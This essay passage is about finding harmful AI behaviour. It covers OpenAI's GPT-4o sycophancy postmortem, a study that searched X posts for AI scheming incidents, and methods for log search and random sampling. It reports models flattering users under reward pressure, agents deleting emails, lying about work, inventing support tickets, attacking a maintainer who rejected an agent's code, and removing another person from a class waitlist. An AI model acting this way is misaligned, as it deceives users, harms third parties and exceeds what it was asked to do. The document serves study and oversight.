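OpenAI ran into the same problem with GPT-4o in April 2025. Its postmortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how an update that flattered people got through training and testing.

In one stage of training, several reward signals score the model's replies, and the model becomes more likely to write replies like those that scored well. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users also tend to approve of replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes that adding this signal, along with other changes, weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

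OpenAI's tests then did not catch the problem. The standard evaluations looked good, but none measured sycophancy. Users also seemed to like the update in an A/B test, in which some got the new version and others kept the old one. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk for some time.

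OpenAI therefore relied on good numbers over a vague feeling. It finished releasing the update on 25 April, began to withdraw it on 28 April, and later called the release "the wrong call".

The testers were experienced model designers who worked closely with the people making the decision. They had far higher status than any user, but OpenAI still discounted their warning, partly because it was hard to put into words. It would have been better to ask the testers what seemed wrong and look for examples, as with a vague report from a shopkeeper. Testers may also feel uneasy about many updates that turn out to be harmless, and OpenAI didn't say in its postmortem how often their unease is justified. The company has since promised to treat problems such as deception and personality as possible reasons to block a release, even when the metrics look good.

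Complaints exposed this fault within days because the flattery was crude enough to annoy people. A milder version might have produced few complaints. The man who believed in his mission would have pressed thumbs-up every night, and a search for worsening moods would have missed his conversations because his mood was improving.

To find harmful behaviour that users enjoy, a developer has to look for it directly. For example, it could search for conversations in which the model agrees that a user has a unique role in history. It could also ask the model to assess the same essay twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's, and measure how much the praise changes. Both methods require someone to think of the fault first. Users' relatives and friends, who see the effects without enjoying the flattery, may notice it sooner.

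### Searching public posts

Without access to developers' logs, outside researchers can still search what users publish. *Scheming in the wild*, from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, looked for posts on X about AI systems that secretly pursued goals their users hadn't set. It also counted related behaviour, such as ignoring an instruction or lying about finished work. The search covered October 2025 to March 2026.

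| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search terms and had an image or a link to a chat | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that a cheap language model considered possibly relevant | 183,420 |
| Posts that Claude Opus 4.6 scored at least 5 out of 9 for evidence | 895 |
| Separate incidents, after the researchers merged duplicates | 698 |

Merging duplicates removed much of the effect of publicity. 112 posts about an agent deleting someone's emails, for example, counted as one incident. Most incidents were minor or had only partial evidence, and 516 of the 698 received the lowest qualifying score. In the only incident that scored 8, an agent published a blog post attacking a volunteer who maintains a widely used software library, after he had rejected the agent's code.

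One post described a problem much like the one Allan Brooks had with ChatGPT. For months, xAI's Grok had told a user about review queues, ticket numbers and human teams that did not exist. A developer that read only the reports it received would not have learned that a competitor's model did the same thing.

Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while possibly relevant posts rose only 1.7-fold. The researchers say this could mean that models misbehaved more often, or that more people were using agents or posting good evidence.

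The researchers had good reasons to be strict about which posts counted as incidents. People can fake screenshots, exaggerate, or mistake an ordinary error for deception, and some posts describe laboratory experiments. Early versions of the scoring prompt also scored posts too high. With 183,420 posts to score, wrongly accepting even 1% would have added about 1,800 false reports, twice the number that qualified. The final prompt therefore told the model to choose the lower score when in doubt, and to check whether "a sceptical AI safety researcher" would find a post genuine and noteworthy before giving it a 7 or more. A post that failed this check could still count as an incident, because the threshold was 5, but the researchers were less likely to examine it closely.

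Other rules probably excluded more people. The prompt gave a score of 0 to any post without a transcript, so an engineer who posted a screenshot of the agent's log could qualify, but a shopkeeper who wrote that the AI had deleted his files could not. One post without a transcript still got through. It showed an email exchange with a malware expert, but it is impossible to tell whether the expert's standing made the difference.

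The prompt also rejected posts from users who seemed to be in a "paranoid/conspiratorial frame of mind". That is sensible when someone announces that a chatbot has confessed to being conscious, but it would also exclude a post by the man with the mission, even though his state of mind is the harm. *Scheming in the wild* discusses in detail only one case of a chatbot feeding paranoia, which came from a lawsuit that Reuters had reported.

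Language was another barrier. The 175 basic terms for suspicious behaviour, such as "sabotage" and "without permission", were all English, and so were the words for alarm or surprise. A Swahili post could still match if it named ChatGPT, included a screenshot and used a listed emoji, such as a skull, but few people would meet all three conditions.

Some design choices were fairer to people with low status. The researchers removed usernames before anyone looked at the posts, and they told the model to judge the behaviour and ignore how alarmed the user sounded. In a test of the scoring on 52 posts, Opus 4.6 agreed with the consensus of two human experts slightly better than the experts agreed with each other (0.77 versus 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement). The test did not cover posts that the search never retrieved.

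The Centre now runs the search continuously as the Loss of Control Observatory, with funding from the UK's AI Security Institute. It had identified 1,664 incidents in 2026 by 9 August, according to IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report. The July total of 306 was almost double June's 158, but June had been quiet, and July's daily average of 9.9 was below the previous peak of 10.5 in March. Over the 30 days to 7 August, the daily average reached a record 11.3.

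Most of this year's incidents came from software developers using AI at work, according to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026). The Observatory warns that its figures are incomplete and wants companies to monitor and disclose serious incidents, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn* (2026). AI developers seem to see much more than the public does. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour in September. It is unclear how many came from users' conversations, so the figure can't be compared directly with the Observatory's count.

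### What logs leave out

Searching conversation logs avoids most of the steps at which user reports get lost. But developers can search only the conversations they hold and have permission to examine. A company may have promised its business customers, for instance, that it won't read their data. People who refuse permission may also differ from those who grant it. If people who discuss an illness refuse more often, medical harms will look rarer than they are.

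Privacy is the strongest argument for relying on reports where they work. Someone who sends a report chooses to share a conversation and can leave parts of it out. A log search examines the conversations of people who made no such choice, except through a setting that many of them may never have opened. Searching for signs of distress is even more intrusive, because it picks out the most private conversations on the service.

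Developers can reduce the intrusion by having models read the conversations and showing staff only summaries. In Anthropic's Clio, introduced in 2024, Claude summarises conversations, leaving out identifying details, and groups the summaries by topic. Staff see a group only if it contains enough different users. This minimum protects individuals but can hide small populations. If it were 50 users, staff would not see a false payment confirmation that affected 12 Swahili speakers unless Claude grouped it with the same fault in other languages. A developer could set a lower minimum for severe harms and let only a few trained staff see those groups.

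Many harms also happen after the conversation ends. The mother in Kano thanks the chatbot for the paracetamol dose, gives her child a big spoonful and closes the app. Without the right dose to compare against, a judge would find nothing wrong in the log. Sentinel can link a prescription to a hospital stay weeks later because the same health plan pays for both. An AI developer has no such record. It could contact a small random sample of users a week or two after they received medical or financial advice and ask what happened next. Some would find the question intrusive, and those harmed most might not answer.

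AI misbehaviour sometimes harms someone other than the user. Eastern Eye describes a member of an Australian gym whose AI agent removed someone else from the waiting list for a popular class to give its user the place. The user hadn't asked for this. The person who was removed had no conversation with the AI for developers to search, and may not have known that an AI was involved.

Groups may also express distress differently. One user swears at the chatbot, another apologises for asking again, and a third stops writing. If the judges learned to recognise frustration mainly from English examples, they may classify polite disappointment in another language as satisfaction. The search would then repeat the bias of the reporting system, and the two sources would seem to confirm each other.

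### Checking the reports with random samples

To check whether either source is misleading, a developer needs some conversations chosen without regard to complaints or mood. It can pick these at random, separately for each language, from the conversations of users who have given permission.

The sample has to be large, because most conversations are harmless. If a fault occurs in one Hausa conversation in 10,000, a sample of 2,000 has an 18% chance of including it, and a sample of 30,000 has a 95% chance. No team could read that many, but a model can judge them. This would cost about $150 per language at the higher of the two prices Liu and colleagues paid for GPT-6.1, and more for long conversations.

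People who read the language then have to check samples of both the conversations the model flagged and those it didn't. Suppose the model flags 300 of the 30,000 conversations. Hausa readers check 100 of the 300 and confirm 40 harms, which suggests about 120 in all the flagged conversations. They also read 500 of the 29,700 unflagged conversations and find one harm, which suggests the model missed about 59. The estimated total is then 179, or 0.6% of conversations.

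Reading those 600 conversations at five minutes each would take 50 hours, and the estimate would still be rough. Finding one harm in 500 conversations could mean that the model missed anywhere from about two to about 330. Readers can narrow this range by focusing on conversations that the model almost flagged, as long as they correct for the uneven selection when they estimate the total. These are private conversations of people who hadn't complained, so the developer should remove names first. It could instead pay volunteers to share their conversations, although they may not resemble other users.

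The developer can now compare the sample with the reports to estimate how readily each group reports. The comparison should cover only harms that are visible in a conversation, because the sample can't reveal the others.

The same readers can test whether the mood search works in their language. Suppose they have found 40 harmful conversations in English and 40 in Hausa, and the model had detected a worsening mood in 16 of the English ones but only six of the Hausa ones. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance, so the developer should either stop using mood to choose which Hausa conversations to examine, or have Hausa speakers write better instructions for the model and test it again.

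Staff can also use reports to test the log search. They can take 50 confirmed Hausa reports and run the search on those conversations, without telling the model that anyone complained. If the search flags only 20, it misses more than half of the harms that users noticed. It probably misses an even larger share of the harms that users didn't notice, since those tend to be harder to see.
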